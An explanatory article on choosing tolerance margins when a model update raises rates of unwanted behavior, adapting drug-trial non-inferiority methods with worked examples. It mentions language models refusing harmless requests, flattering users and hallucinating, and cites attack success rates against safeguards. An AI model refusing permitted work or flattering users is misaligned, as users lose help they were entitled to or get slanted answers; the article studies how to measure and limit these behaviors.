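# Setting tolerance margins for regressions in language model behavior rates

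## What a tolerance margin decides

Large language models are updated often, and each new version changes how the model behaves as well as what it can do. Some behaviors are unwanted, such as telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), stating invented facts (hallucination) or refusing harmless requests. To measure one of these, an evaluator collects a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts and asks people or another model to mark which replies show the behavior. The behavior rate is the share of replies that do. *FutureBench* (2026), for example, measures how often a model adopts a false answer from a passage in its prompt, over a common set of 902 items. The rate depends on the prompts, so 4% on questions designed to provoke flattery does not mean the same thing as 4% on everyday traffic.

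The incumbent is the version now in use, and the candidate is its proposed replacement. A regression is a rise in the rate of an unwanted behavior from one version to the next (unrelated here to the statistical technique). The tolerance margin, or margin, is the largest regression the developer will accept, and the developer sets it before seeing the results.

Two versions of a model almost never score exactly the same, even when the update hasn't changed the behavior. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a flattering reply one time and a frank one the next. Training also improves some replies and worsens others. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested successive versions of two small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate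 on 21% of the questions shifted by more than noise would explain, and almost half of those shifts were for the worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and success rates shifted on 28% of the questions. When single replies from the two Llama versions were compared, a quarter of the questions that seemed to have flipped had not reliably changed. The paper measured correct answers, not bad behavior, but there is no obvious reason why only accuracy should move this way.

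"No increase" is a poor release criterion. If the candidate and incumbent have the same true rate, the candidate will measure worse about half the time, so a developer who required no measured increase would reject about half of all harmless updates. Testing on more prompts makes the measured differences smaller, but they are still as likely to be increases as decreases. An update also usually brings benefits, such as better code or lower cost, that may justify a small regression, and someone has to decide how small it must be. A developer who sees a rate go from 4.0% to 4.5% and ships anyway has accepted a regression of half a percentage point, even if nobody wrote that number down. Stating the margin in advance lets others dispute it before a release. With the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, the dispute came after the release.

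*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) defines a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and uses 2 points for the accuracy of the decision models it studies. The idea comes from drug trials, which derive the margin from the standard drug's advantage over placebo. M1 is a cautious estimate of the whole advantage, and M2 is the part of it that a new drug may lose.

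### Three release rules

A margin does not settle a release by itself, because the developer never sees the true regression. What the evaluation yields is an estimate with a standard error, which is the typical size of its miss. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, separate three ways of comparing such an estimate with a margin. They write for scores where higher is better; for rates of unwanted behavior the signs flip, and the rules become:

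1. **Point estimate.** Accept the candidate if the estimated regression is no larger than the margin.
2. **No detected harm.** Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the estimate. Accept unless the result is still above the margin.
3. **Non-inferiority test.** Add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. Accept only if the result is below the margin.

Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed regression gives the upper bound of its one-sided 95% confidence interval, because 5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The non-inferiority test passes when this bound is below the margin, which happens at most 5% of the time if the true regression is at least as large as the margin.

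The formulas for the no-detected-harm rule and the non-inferiority test differ by a plus sign, but uncertainty affects their results in opposite ways. Testing on fewer prompts increases the standard error, which makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder. A developer who follows the no-detected-harm rule can therefore get most updates through by testing them on very few prompts.

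The mistake behind that rule is common. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a handbook for engineers, warns that a non-significant difference is as compatible with too little data as with real equivalence. *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, a post by Nettiksimmons for data scientists who compare versions of a website, likens the mistake to searching four-fifths of a room for a backpack, not finding it, and concluding that it is somewhere else.

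Zhang and colleagues compared three decision rules by simulating a harmful update, one that loses 2.2 points on average when the developer tolerates a loss of 2. Each simulated evaluation has 512 examples, and on each example the candidate scores either 20 points above the incumbent or 20 points below. Over 20,000 repetitions with a single test set, the harmful update passed the point-estimate rule in 41% of trials, the no-detected-harm rule in 93%, and the non-inferiority test in 3%.

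These numbers come from a hard case, in which the update is only 0.2 points beyond the limit. The standard error with 512 examples is about 0.9 points, so comparing the estimate with the margin is not much better than tossing a coin. Zhang and colleagues also consider an update that loses 20 points against a tolerance of 5, measured with a standard error of 10. The no-detected-harm rule passes it 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, the point-estimate rule would pass it about 7% of the time. The point-estimate rule therefore screens out large regressions tolerably well but performs badly near the limit, while the no-detected-harm rule is weak in both cases whenever the evaluation is noisy.

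The laxer rules are still reasonable in some cases. The no-detected-harm rule limits false alarms about safe updates, which might be the right priority if the incumbent had a serious security flaw and each week of delay did damage. The point-estimate rule suits a developer for whom wrongly releasing an update is about as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

The non-inferiority test blocks many harmless updates when there is little data. In the same simulations, an update that was truly one point better than the incumbent passed only 48% of the time with 128 examples, compared with 96% with 512. Zhang and colleagues also tried a strict version of the test on small networks that read handwritten digits, with about 36 examples per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. It rejected the proposed update in all ten runs, including five in which further training had raised average accuracy. The test is supposed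 to keep the incumbent when evidence is thin, but this means a developer who never collects enough evidence can't ship any updates.

Requiring a candidate to pass tests on several behaviors makes safe updates more likely to be rejected. With 512 examples per test, the share of safe updates that passed every test fell from 96% with one test to 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Each test can stay at the 5% level without any correction, because a harmful candidate would still have to pass a test it should fail.

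The test is routine in medicine. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes the CAP-IT trial, which compared lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin with the usual ones in children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 points. The difference in the main outcome was 0.1 points, with an upper bound of 3.9, so the investigators accepted the result as non-inferior. Language model researchers have begun to use the same procedure. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a compressed coding model passes if the upper bound on its loss is below 3 points, or about 16 of 542 tasks. All the verdicts hold for any margin in the narrow range from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

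### The running example

Suppose a developer gives the same 10,000 prompts to an incumbent and a candidate. The prompts are unrelated to one another, and the grading is correct. The incumbent shows some unwanted behavior on 400 of them (4.0%) and the candidate on 450 (4.5%). This invented update is the running example. The two totals leave out how far the two sets of bad replies overlap, and the calculation needs that too:

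| | Candidate shows it | Candidate does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent shows it | 275 | 125 | 400 |
| Incumbent does not | 175 | 9,425 | 9,600 |
| Total | 450 | 9,550 | 10,000 |

The behavior is new on 175 prompts (1.75%) and has gone away on 125 (1.25%). The discordance rate, the share of prompts on which the two versions differ in showing the behavior, is therefore 3%. The other 97% of prompts provide no evidence about which version is worse.

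To get from the table to a verdict, give each prompt a score of +1 if only the candidate shows the behavior, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. (Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, score changes in accuracy in the same way.) The average score is the estimated regression:

(175 − 125) / 10,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 points.

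The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every discordant prompt has a square of 1 and every other prompt a square of 0, so the average square is simply the discordance rate:

0.03 − 0.005² = 0.029975.

Dividing by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error:

√(0.029975 / 10,000) = 0.00173, or 0.173 points.

And the upper bound is

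0.5 + 1.645 × 0.173 = 0.785 points.

The candidate therefore passes the non-inferiority test at a margin of 1 point and fails it at 0.5. At 0.5 it would barely pass the point-estimate rule, because the estimate equals the margin, and would easily pass the no-detected-harm rule, because the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is 0.215 points. The candidate passes all three rules at a margin of 1 point and fails all three at 0.2, so the choice of rule can change the outcome only at margins between those values.

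Because 0.215 is above zero, the candidate is almost certainly worse than the incumbent, yet it passes at a margin of 1 point. Tolerating a regression means accepting candidates that are worse by less than the margin. Nettiksimmons cites a check from the European drug regulator's guidelines that applies here. Anyone who would not accept a result whose whole confidence interval lies on the worse side of zero but inside the margin has chosen the wrong margin.

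Testing both versions on the same prompts reduces the standard error. Some prompts elicit the behavior more often than others, and a paired comparison cancels out that variation. If the developer had tested each version on a separate set of 10,000 prompts, the standard error would have been 0.285 points and the upper bound 0.97, only just within the 1-point margin. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two designs on 40 pairings of models and tasks from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the number of prompts needed by a median factor of 2.15.

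How much pairing saves depends on how closely related the versions are. In Kotawala's data, two successive releases of one model, calme-3.1 and calme-3.2, differed in correctness on 364 of 12,032 questions, or 3%. Two unrelated models on the same list differed on 26%. Those figures concern right and wrong answers, so they support a discordance rate of 3% only by analogy. The behavior considered here is too rare for the rate to approach 26%. Even if the two versions misbehaved on entirely unconnected prompts, the rate would be about 8%.

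The assumption that the prompts are unrelated may be wrong. Evaluation sets often contain many variants of one template, and a model that flatters on one variant will probably flatter on the next, so 10,000 prompts can provide only as much information as a far smaller number of unrelated ones. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated data with strong dependence inside groups and found that 95% intervals that ignored the grouping often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Using real benchmark questions grouped by subject, Kotawala estimated that accounting for the grouping increased the variance by a median factor of 1.9, and by a factor of more than 30 for one pair of models. In the running example, a factor of 1.9 would raise the upper bound to about 0.89 points, and the candidate would still pass at a margin of 1 point. It would fail if the factor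 were above 3.1.

### Why a smaller margin costs so much more

Before running the evaluation, the developer can work out how many prompts it needs. Hong and colleagues give the general formula for two models tested on the same data. For a candidate whose true rate equals the incumbent's, it reduces to

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × discordance rate / margin².

The 1.645 is the multiplier from the test itself. The 0.842 sets the power, meaning the chance that a candidate with no true regression passes, at 80%. With a discordance rate of 3%:

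| Margin | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 1,855 |
| 0.5 points | about 7,420 |
| 0.2 points | about 46,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. For a candidate with no true regression to pass 80% of the time, the margin must be about 2.5 standard errors (1.645 + 0.842) from zero. Halving the margin therefore requires halving the standard error, which takes four times as many prompts because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) finds that the number of human labels a developer needs to certify that an update does no harm also scales with the inverse square of the tolerance. The formula also seems to hold in simulation. Hong and colleagues simulated a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.01 on a standard classification score. With the 7,200 observations given by the formula, the candidate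 passed 80.2% of the time.

All of this supposes that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent. If it is somewhat worse, the margin in the formula gives way to the margin minus the true regression. A candidate that is truly half a point worse needs about 7,420 prompts to pass reliably at a margin of 1 point, not 1,855. At a margin of half a point it would pass only about 5% of the time however many prompts the developer added. So if the estimate in the running example is accurate, a bigger evaluation will not rescue the candidate at that margin. (Nettiksimmons has this backwards because of a sign error. The post gives 1,737 users per group for a version that is slightly worse, down from 2,103 for an equal one, when the number ought to rise to about 2,600.)

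Prompts cost little compared with the people who grade the replies. Zhou and colleagues point out that no grading is needed where two versions give identical answers, which saves a lot of grading on multiple-choice questions. It saves much less for a behavior like sycophancy, where replies are free text and rarely match word for word, so a person or an automated grader has to read nearly all of them.

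Developers may also want to grade replies as they come in and stop once the result looks clear. Zhou and colleagues warn that repeating an ordinary test this way, and stopping at the first success, raises the error rate above its stated level. Some methods allow continuous checking, but in Kotawala's leaderboard data a threshold of that kind roughly doubled the number of prompts required. Testing many candidates on the same prompts also raises the error rate. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful, and released any that passed, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the candidates reduced that to 3.0%.

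Zhang and colleagues advise setting tolerances by what they mean in the application, not by how uncertain the measurement of a favored candidate is. With costs like these, though, a developer may be tempted to choose a margin to fit the budget. A developer who can afford to grade 1,855 prompts has an 80% chance of passing a harmless update with a 1-point margin but only about a 34% chance with a half-point margin, so 1 point starts to look reasonable for reasons unrelated to users.

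## How clinical trials anchor a margin in placebo history

Suppose a standard drug cures 40% of patients and a placebo cures 30%. Investigators compare a new drug with the standard one, using a margin of 12 points, and the new drug passes. It might still cure only 30% of patients, which is 10 points worse than the standard drug and no better than the placebo. Enrolling more patients would not help, because any margin above 10 points lets a useless drug pass.

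A placebo group in the same trial would expose the problem, but doctors cannot ethically give patients a placebo when an existing drug prevents death or permanent injury. Investigators therefore have to rely on older trials that compared the standard drug with a placebo. If the standard drug reliably beat placebo by 10 points in those trials, and still does, a new drug that does less than 10 points worse than the standard drug must have some effect.

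The US Food and Drug Administration set out this method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). M2, the loss that doctors would accept, can never exceed M1, the standard drug's whole effect. This limit applies even when doctors would consider a larger loss harmless, because a trial with a larger margin cannot show that the new drug has any effect.

### From old trials to a margin

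The FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, is the simplest case in the guidance. The standard drug was streptokinase. Analysts pooled all the available trials of streptokinase against placebo and estimated that it lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points. Chance could have made that figure too high, so they took the cautious end of its 95% confidence interval, 2.1 points, as M1. The agency then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of the benefit. With a preserved fraction of 0.5,

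M2 = (1 − 0.5) × 2.1 = 1.05 points.

The INJECT trial of reteplase ruled out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 percentage points, and the FDA approved the drug. The 1.05 is the product of 2.1, which came from data, and 0.5, which was a judgment.

The cautious end of the interval depends on the trials used to calculate it. The FDA expects analysts to include every relevant trial, because leaving out one that found no benefit inflates M1. When the trials disagree by more than chance would explain, the pooled interval should widen, which lowers M1. A single past trial can't show how much the effect varies from study to study, so in that case the agency suggests using the cautious end of a 99% interval instead.

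Drug regulators also use a stricter test than the one in the running example. They usually add 1.96 standard errors to the estimate instead of 1.645, which cuts the chance of passing a drug that is exactly at the margin from 5% to 2.5%. With 1.96, the upper bound in the running example would be 0.84 points instead of 0.785.

### The calculation on a ratio scale

Many margins are ratios, and ratios need a different arithmetic. The guidance works through the case of ximelagatran, a blood thinner that its makers tested against warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Six earlier trials had compared warfarin with placebo, counting mainly strokes:

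| Trial | Events per 100 patient-years, warfarin | Events per 100 patient-years, placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFASAK | 2.18 | 5.28 | 0.41 |
| BAATAF | 0.62 | 2.99 | 0.21 |
| EAFT | 4.14 | 13.3 | 0.31 |
| CAFA | 2.95 | 4.56 | 0.65 |
| SPAF I | 3.08 | 8.20 | 0.38 |
| SPINAF | 1.84 | 4.97 | 0.37 |

The pooled ratio was 0.361, with a 95% interval from 0.248 to 0.527. The cautious end is 0.527, meaning that warfarin prevents at least 47% of events. A drug with no effect would then cause

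1 / 0.527 = 1.898

times as many events as warfarin, so M1 is 1.898. The FDA again wanted to preserve half of the effect. Ratios multiply, so half of a ratio is its square root:

M2 = √1.898 = 1.378.

A drug with 1.378 times as many events as warfarin is exactly halfway between warfarin and placebo in ratio terms, because placebo has 1.378 times as many events as the drug and 1.898 times as many as warfarin. Halving warfarin's 47% risk reduction instead would have given a looser margin of 1.449.

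In the new trial, SPORTIF V, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times as many events as patients on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end is above both M2 and M1, so by this method the trial did not even show that ximelagatran was better than no treatment. The interval is also consistent with ximelagatran being slightly better than warfarin.

The table also shows the reason for the choice of scale. The placebo patients in EAFT had all recently had a stroke or near-stroke, and their event rate was more than four times that of the placebo patients in BAATAF. Warfarin's benefit ranges from 1.6 to 9.2 percentage points, but the ratios vary much less, apart from the one in CAFA, which its investigators stopped early.

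### How much of the effect to preserve

Trials of heart and circulation drugs customarily aim to preserve half of the standard drug's effect. For antibiotics, whose effects are usually large, the common margin is 10 to 15 percentage points. The FDA lists clinical reasons for changing the margin, such as whether a treatment failure is irreversible. It also acknowledges that trials preserving more than half of a heart drug's effect are usually too large to run, so sponsors seldom attempt them even where a stricter margin would make clinical sense. Developers with a small grading budget are similarly tempted to choose a looser margin because it requires fewer graded responses.

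The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, takes a stricter position in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The agency says that if a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a relevant loss, sponsors should admit that they cannot demonstrate what they hoped to, rather than choose a margin wide enough for the trial to meet.

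The agencies also differ on whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow a wider margin for a drug with fewer side effects. EMA does not accept assumed advantages as a reason to widen the margin at the planning stage. The sponsor has to demonstrate them in the trial, and EMA then weighs them against the loss of efficacy when it decides on approval. A developer whose candidate model writes better code but flatters users more has to choose between the same two approaches. EMA's seems safer, because under the FDA's the margin will already have been widened if the expected benefit fails to appear.

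Preserving a fraction of the standard treatment's effect can also give too wide a margin when that treatment works very well. EMA points out that a large effect over placebo does not make a large loss acceptable. The protocol of the CALIPSO trial, *Multicentre, adaptive, double-blind, three-arm, placebo-controlled, non-inferiority trial examining antimicrobial prophylaxis duration*, cites four earlier trials in heart surgery patients, which showed that preventive antibiotics lowered the rate of wound infection by at least 8.1 percentage points. The investigators considered a margin of that size clinically unacceptable, and their clinical experts agreed on 2.5 points. Preserving half of the effect would have allowed about four extra infections per 100 patients.

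### The objection that M2 is subjective

When the FDA published its draft guidance in 2010, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) asked it to drop M2. EFSPI's *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"* described the choice of a preserved fraction as "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood". Companies consult different advisers, so they will arrive at different margins for the same disease. Halving the margin also quadruples the number of patients required in a trial, or the number of prompts required in a model evaluation.

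EFSPI's more serious complaint was that the requirement was unfair. A drug tested against placebo needs only to show an effect above zero, while a drug tested against an existing treatment must also keep a share of that treatment's effect. One drug could therefore be approved and an equally good one rejected because their makers tested them differently. EFSPI argued that M1 should be enough, and that if regulators want new drugs to match old ones, they should require it wherever an effective treatment exists, regardless of trial design.

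The FDA answers by pointing to the reason for leaving out the placebo group. If denying trial patients the benefit of the standard drug is wrong, it is hard to see why a new drug that loses most of that benefit should be acceptable. With M1 alone as the margin, a heart attack drug could have passed while causing almost 21 more deaths per 1,000 patients than streptokinase. The agency also cites a 1995 federal policy requiring new drugs for life-threatening or contagious diseases to be as effective as the approved alternatives. The double standard is real, but it mostly applies to diseases where an effective treatment prevents serious harm, because placebo trials are unethical for those diseases.

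EFSPI is right that M2 is a judgment, but removing it means judging that losing nearly all of the old drug's effect is tolerable. The FDA treats M1 and M2 differently for this reason. It would rarely accept a trial that failed to rule out M1, but it might accept one that showed 48% of the effect preserved where the plan called for 50%. The final guidance kept M2 and, according to the trade publication Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, did not redefine it.

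In its draft, EMA partly accepts EFSPI's position by separating two aims. If a sponsor wants to show only that a drug beats placebo, the preserved fraction is a safety allowance against errors in the historical comparison. If the sponsor wants to show that the drug is acceptably close to the standard one, a preserved fraction is not enough, and the margin needs its own clinical justification.

### One test or two steps

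The margins for reteplase and ximelagatran were set with the fixed-margin method, in which analysts use the old trials to calculate a single margin and then test the new trial against it. In the synthesis method, analysts add the new drug's measured difference from the standard drug to the standard drug's historical difference from placebo, and test the sum without setting a margin.

The two methods combine uncertainty differently. If the old trials have a standard error of *a* and the new trial has one of *b*, the fixed-margin method in effect uses *a* + *b*, and the synthesis method uses √(*a*² + *b*²), which is always smaller. The sum is 41% larger than the square root when *a* and *b* are equal, which is the largest possible difference, and the two are nearly the same when one standard error is much larger than the other.

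The ximelagatran figures show that the choice can matter. On a logarithmic scale, where ratios add, the drug was 0.329 worse than warfarin (standard error 0.216), and warfarin was 1.02 better than placebo (standard error 0.154). To test whether ximelagatran beats placebo at all:

- Difference from placebo: 0.329 − 1.02 = −0.691
- Fixed margin: −0.691 / (0.216 + 0.154) = −1.87
- Synthesis: −0.691 / √(0.216² + 0.154²) = −2.60

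A result must be below −1.96 to pass. The synthesis method therefore shows that ximelagatran works, but the fixed-margin method does not. (The interval reported for warfarin suggests a standard error closer to 0.19 than 0.154, but either value leads to the same conclusions.) The guidance itself reports the stricter test, in which the drug must preserve half of warfarin's effect. Ximelagatran fails that test under both methods, with −0.62 for the fixed margin and −0.79 for synthesis.

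The smaller standard error is correct if the standard drug's effect has not changed since the old trials. If it has changed, the synthesis method leaves no room for the error, while the fixed-margin method leaves a little. EMA warns that sponsors cannot know in advance how much room they will have, because it depends on the standard error of a trial they have not yet run. Sponsors should therefore not treat this room as a substitute for preserving part of the effect.

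The synthesis method also makes the margin harder to debate before a trial, because the sponsor can fix the share of the effect to preserve but not the number of extra deaths or infections that this share permits. The result is also expressed as a percentage of the effect. When the FDA applied the method to two trials of the cancer drug Xeloda, it found that one trial ruled out losing more than 90% of the standard treatment's effect on survival, and the other ruled out losing more than 39%. A patient would find these figures hard to interpret.

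The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for M1 and accepts synthesis for M2. EFSPI considered this inconsistent, since a method good enough for one limit ought to be good enough for the other. The FDA's position is easier to defend on the grounds that extra caution matters more for M1, where a mistake may put a useless drug on the market.

### When the old effect no longer holds

Both methods rely on the constancy assumption that the standard drug has the same effect in the new trial as in the old ones. If its effect has shrunk from 10 points to 4, a new drug that does 5 points worse than the standard drug is worse than placebo but can still pass at a margin of 5. Researchers cannot detect this from the new trial, because it has no placebo group.

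The effect can shrink because patients are doing better even without the drug. Mortality among placebo patients was falling over the years in which researchers tested streptokinase, so a drug that prevented a constant share of deaths would have saved fewer lives over time. The FDA therefore set the margin for the next clot-dissolving drug, tenecteplase, as a ratio. A ratio helps only if the proportional effect is constant, which it may not be when other treatments change. ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure when patients took them with diuretics and often digoxin. Patients now also take beta blockers and spironolactone, and the FDA says it does not know whether the old benefit remains.

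Sometimes the placebo history is too inconsistent to use. Six large trials tested aspirin against placebo after a heart attack. The five smaller ones all favored aspirin, but in the largest, the death rate was 10.9% with aspirin and 9.7% with placebo. The pooled ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, the cautious estimate of aspirin's effect is zero, and there is no M1 to divide. Drugs for depression, anxiety and pain have the same problem, because even well-run trials often fail to show a difference between an effective drug and a placebo.

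A carelessly run new trial can also break the assumption. If patients skip their pills or staff misclassify outcomes, the two drugs will look more alike than they are. Such errors usually cause a trial designed to show a difference to fail, but they help one designed to show that there is little difference. Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference assay sensitivity. Without a placebo group, they have to infer it from past trials and the quality of the new one.

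No statistical test can confirm constancy. The FDA advises analysts who doubt it to lower M1 for specific reasons, such as a weaker effect in women when the new trial enrolls more women, and discourages automatically halving it. The EMA asks sponsors to discuss in the protocol how constancy could plausibly be violated and to preserve enough of the effect to allow for those violations.

### Where the guidance stands in 2026

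The FDA has not replaced its 2016 guidance. The agency's catalogue entry, FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), lists it as final, and FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the drafts its drug center planned for the year, includes no revision. The agency's June 2026 draft on proving that drugs work, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is due to replace separate guidance from 1998.

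EMA's draft is meant to replace a 2005 guideline on choosing margins and a shorter paper from 2000. Consultation closed on May 31, 2026, and the agency's web page, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, still listed the text as a draft in August. In one change toward the American approach, the draft expects sponsors to preserve a fraction of the standard drug's effect when showing that a new drug beats placebo. According to EFSPI, the old guideline rejected margins based on a percentage of that effect even for this purpose.

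Both agencies' texts draw on two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across countries. E9 covers statistics, including the fixed-margin method, and E10 covers the choice of control group. According to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, E10 bases the margin on statistical reasoning and clinical judgment, and generally on earlier placebo trials under similar conditions. EMA's draft still refers sponsors to E9, its addendum and E10, and the FDA's 2026 agenda includes no revision of either guideline.

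### What a sycophancy rate lacks

Drug investigators know what a placebo is but are often not allowed to use one. Language model developers can run a discarded model on test prompts without harming anyone, but it is unclear which model counts as untreated. An untrained network produces gibberish, and a partly trained model may flatter users more or less than the incumbent does. The next section considers possible stand-ins for a placebo. If the chosen stand-in were less sycophantic than the incumbent, M1 would be negative and the method would allow no regression.

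Six past trials measured warfarin's effect on much the same outcome. Two published sycophancy rates usually come from different prompts and different graders, so pooling them would not estimate any single quantity. The FDA sometimes accepts weaker historical evidence. For bacterial pneumonia, it relies on old hospital records in which 31% to 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of treated ones, and it considers a margin of about 10 percentage points valid. But it would not derive a 15-point margin from historical cure rates of 40% without treatment and 55% with it, because a change in how doctors define the disease could produce a gap that small. Similarly, a change of grader could produce a gap of a few points between two sycophancy rates.

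A margin based on a past effect assumes that the effect still holds. This is harder to defend for a language model than for warfarin, which is the same molecule it was in 1989. An incumbent model lasts only until the next release, and an estimate of how much less it flatters than some baseline applies only to that version. The shifts that Cacioli found between successive versions suggest that little of the effect may carry over. Unlike doctors, developers can avoid the assumption if they keep the baseline model, because they can test it again beside the incumbent and the candidate, on the same prompts and with the same grader. EMA considers a three-arm trial of this kind the best design scientifically. Developers would still need a good grader, because one that missed half of all flattering replies would shrink the measured regression in the running example from 0.5 points to 0.25.

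The placebo method gives no verdict on the running example because nobody has measured an M1. With half of the effect preserved, the candidate passes only if M1 is more than twice the candidate's upper bound of 0.785 points, or about 1.57 points. The untreated model, whatever it was, would have to show the behavior on more than about 5.6% of the prompts, and on more still once the developer allowed for measurement error.

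The method also may not suit unwanted behavior. The FDA expressly gives no recommendations for using non-inferiority designs to evaluate safety. The method assumes that a drug has a benefit to lose, and that this benefit is gone once the drug does no better than placebo. Sycophancy is more like a side effect, which can keep getting worse without reaching any such point. The EMA's draft does cover safety comparisons, and it bases the margin on how large an increase in risk is acceptable, as the FDA did with its limits on heart risk.

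## Margins as a fraction of a measured improvement

Training a model to flatter less is a treatment, though sycophancy itself may resemble a side effect. A developer can measure how far such a mitigation (any change meant to reduce an unwanted behavior) lowered the behavior rate, and could use that measurement in place of the missing data from placebo comparisons. The developer would then require each update to keep most of that reduction.

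This anchor is sounder than the medical one in one respect, because a developer who has kept the unmitigated model can retest it with each update and doesn't need the constancy assumption. The margin also shouldn't exceed the measured improvement, since an update that loses all of that improvement returns the behavior rate to its level before the mitigation.

Suppose the developer in the running example has kept a copy of the incumbent that never received the mitigation, and it shows the behavior on 12% of the 10,000 prompts. The incumbent's rate is 4.0%, so the mitigation achieved a drop of 8 points. If the two versions misbehave on unconnected prompts, the 95% interval for that drop begins at about 7.3 points. The developer takes 7 as the cautious estimate, M1, to leave some room for prompts that resemble one another. Preserving half of the gain gives a margin of

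(1 − 0.5) × 7 = 3.5 points,

and preserving 90% gives

(1 − 0.9) × 7 = 0.7 points.

The candidate's upper bound is 0.785 points, so it easily passes with a margin of 3.5 points and narrowly fails with a margin of 0.7 points. It fails once the preserved fraction rises above about 89%.

The candidate's measured rate of 4.5% keeps 7.5 of the 8 points, or 94% of the gain, but the candidate still fails at 90% because the test uses the low end of the gain and the high end of the regression. With the plain estimate of 8 points, the margin would be 0.8 and the candidate would just pass. The 50% rule is much looser. With enough prompts, it would accept a candidate with a true rate close to 7.5%, almost twice the incumbent's.

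### What could stand in for a placebo

The closest match to a placebo is the same model without the mitigation. A developer can train two copies that differ only in the mitigation. If the mitigation is just an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation, the developer can delete the instruction instead of training a second copy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts affect replies less than further training does, so the margin for this kind of mitigation would probably be small.

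OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) comes close to such a comparison. It describes an update to ChatGPT's default model that cut undesired replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. If the reduction was 65%, a margin that preserves half of the gain would let those replies become 1.9 times as common as they are after the update. If it was 80%, they could become three times as common. A margin set as a fixed fraction of the gain therefore allows a larger proportional increase when the mitigation is more effective.

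Margins based on this stand-in also vary widely between tests. *Safin-1.5* (2026) reports that safety training cut the success rate of one type of attack on a model's safeguards from 82% to 6%, and that of another set of attacks from 2.10% to 0.35%. Preserving half of each gain would permit a rise of 38 percentage points on the first test, which a developer would probably find hard to defend, and 0.9 points on the second.

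A model from before alignment training is another possibility. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then turn it into an assistant with example conversations and training on preferred replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage for three open models. These are the rates for the base model and the final one:

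| Model | Drops a correct answer when the user objects | Agrees with the user's opinion | Flatters in personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

On two of the three tests the assistant is more sycophantic than the base model, so there is no gain to preserve and the rule allows no regression. Even on the test where the assistants improved, the result depends on which training stage is used as the baseline. OLMo 3 scored 60.5% after training on example conversations and 67.9% at the end of training, where lower is better. A developer who used the earlier checkpoint as the baseline instead of the base model would measure a loss of 7.4 points rather than a gain of 10.5.

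In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints, including Tülu 3 and its base model. They found that base models largely keep their answers when a user objects without giving a reason, and that every later checkpoint gives in more often. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for Tülu 3. Yao and colleagues read the model's probabilities for each multiple-choice letter, while Yang and colleagues graded free-text replies to increasingly forceful objections and discarded incoherent ones. Both methods seem reasonable, but one gives an M1 above zero and the other an M1 below zero.

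Hallucination poses the same problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that base models made confident factual errors on only 0.2% to 0.5% of 22,267 questions, and that alignment training multiplied these errors. Both this finding and the sycophancy results suggest that a base model is a poor placebo. Alignment training makes the model an assistant, and any effect it has on a particular unwanted behavior is incidental.

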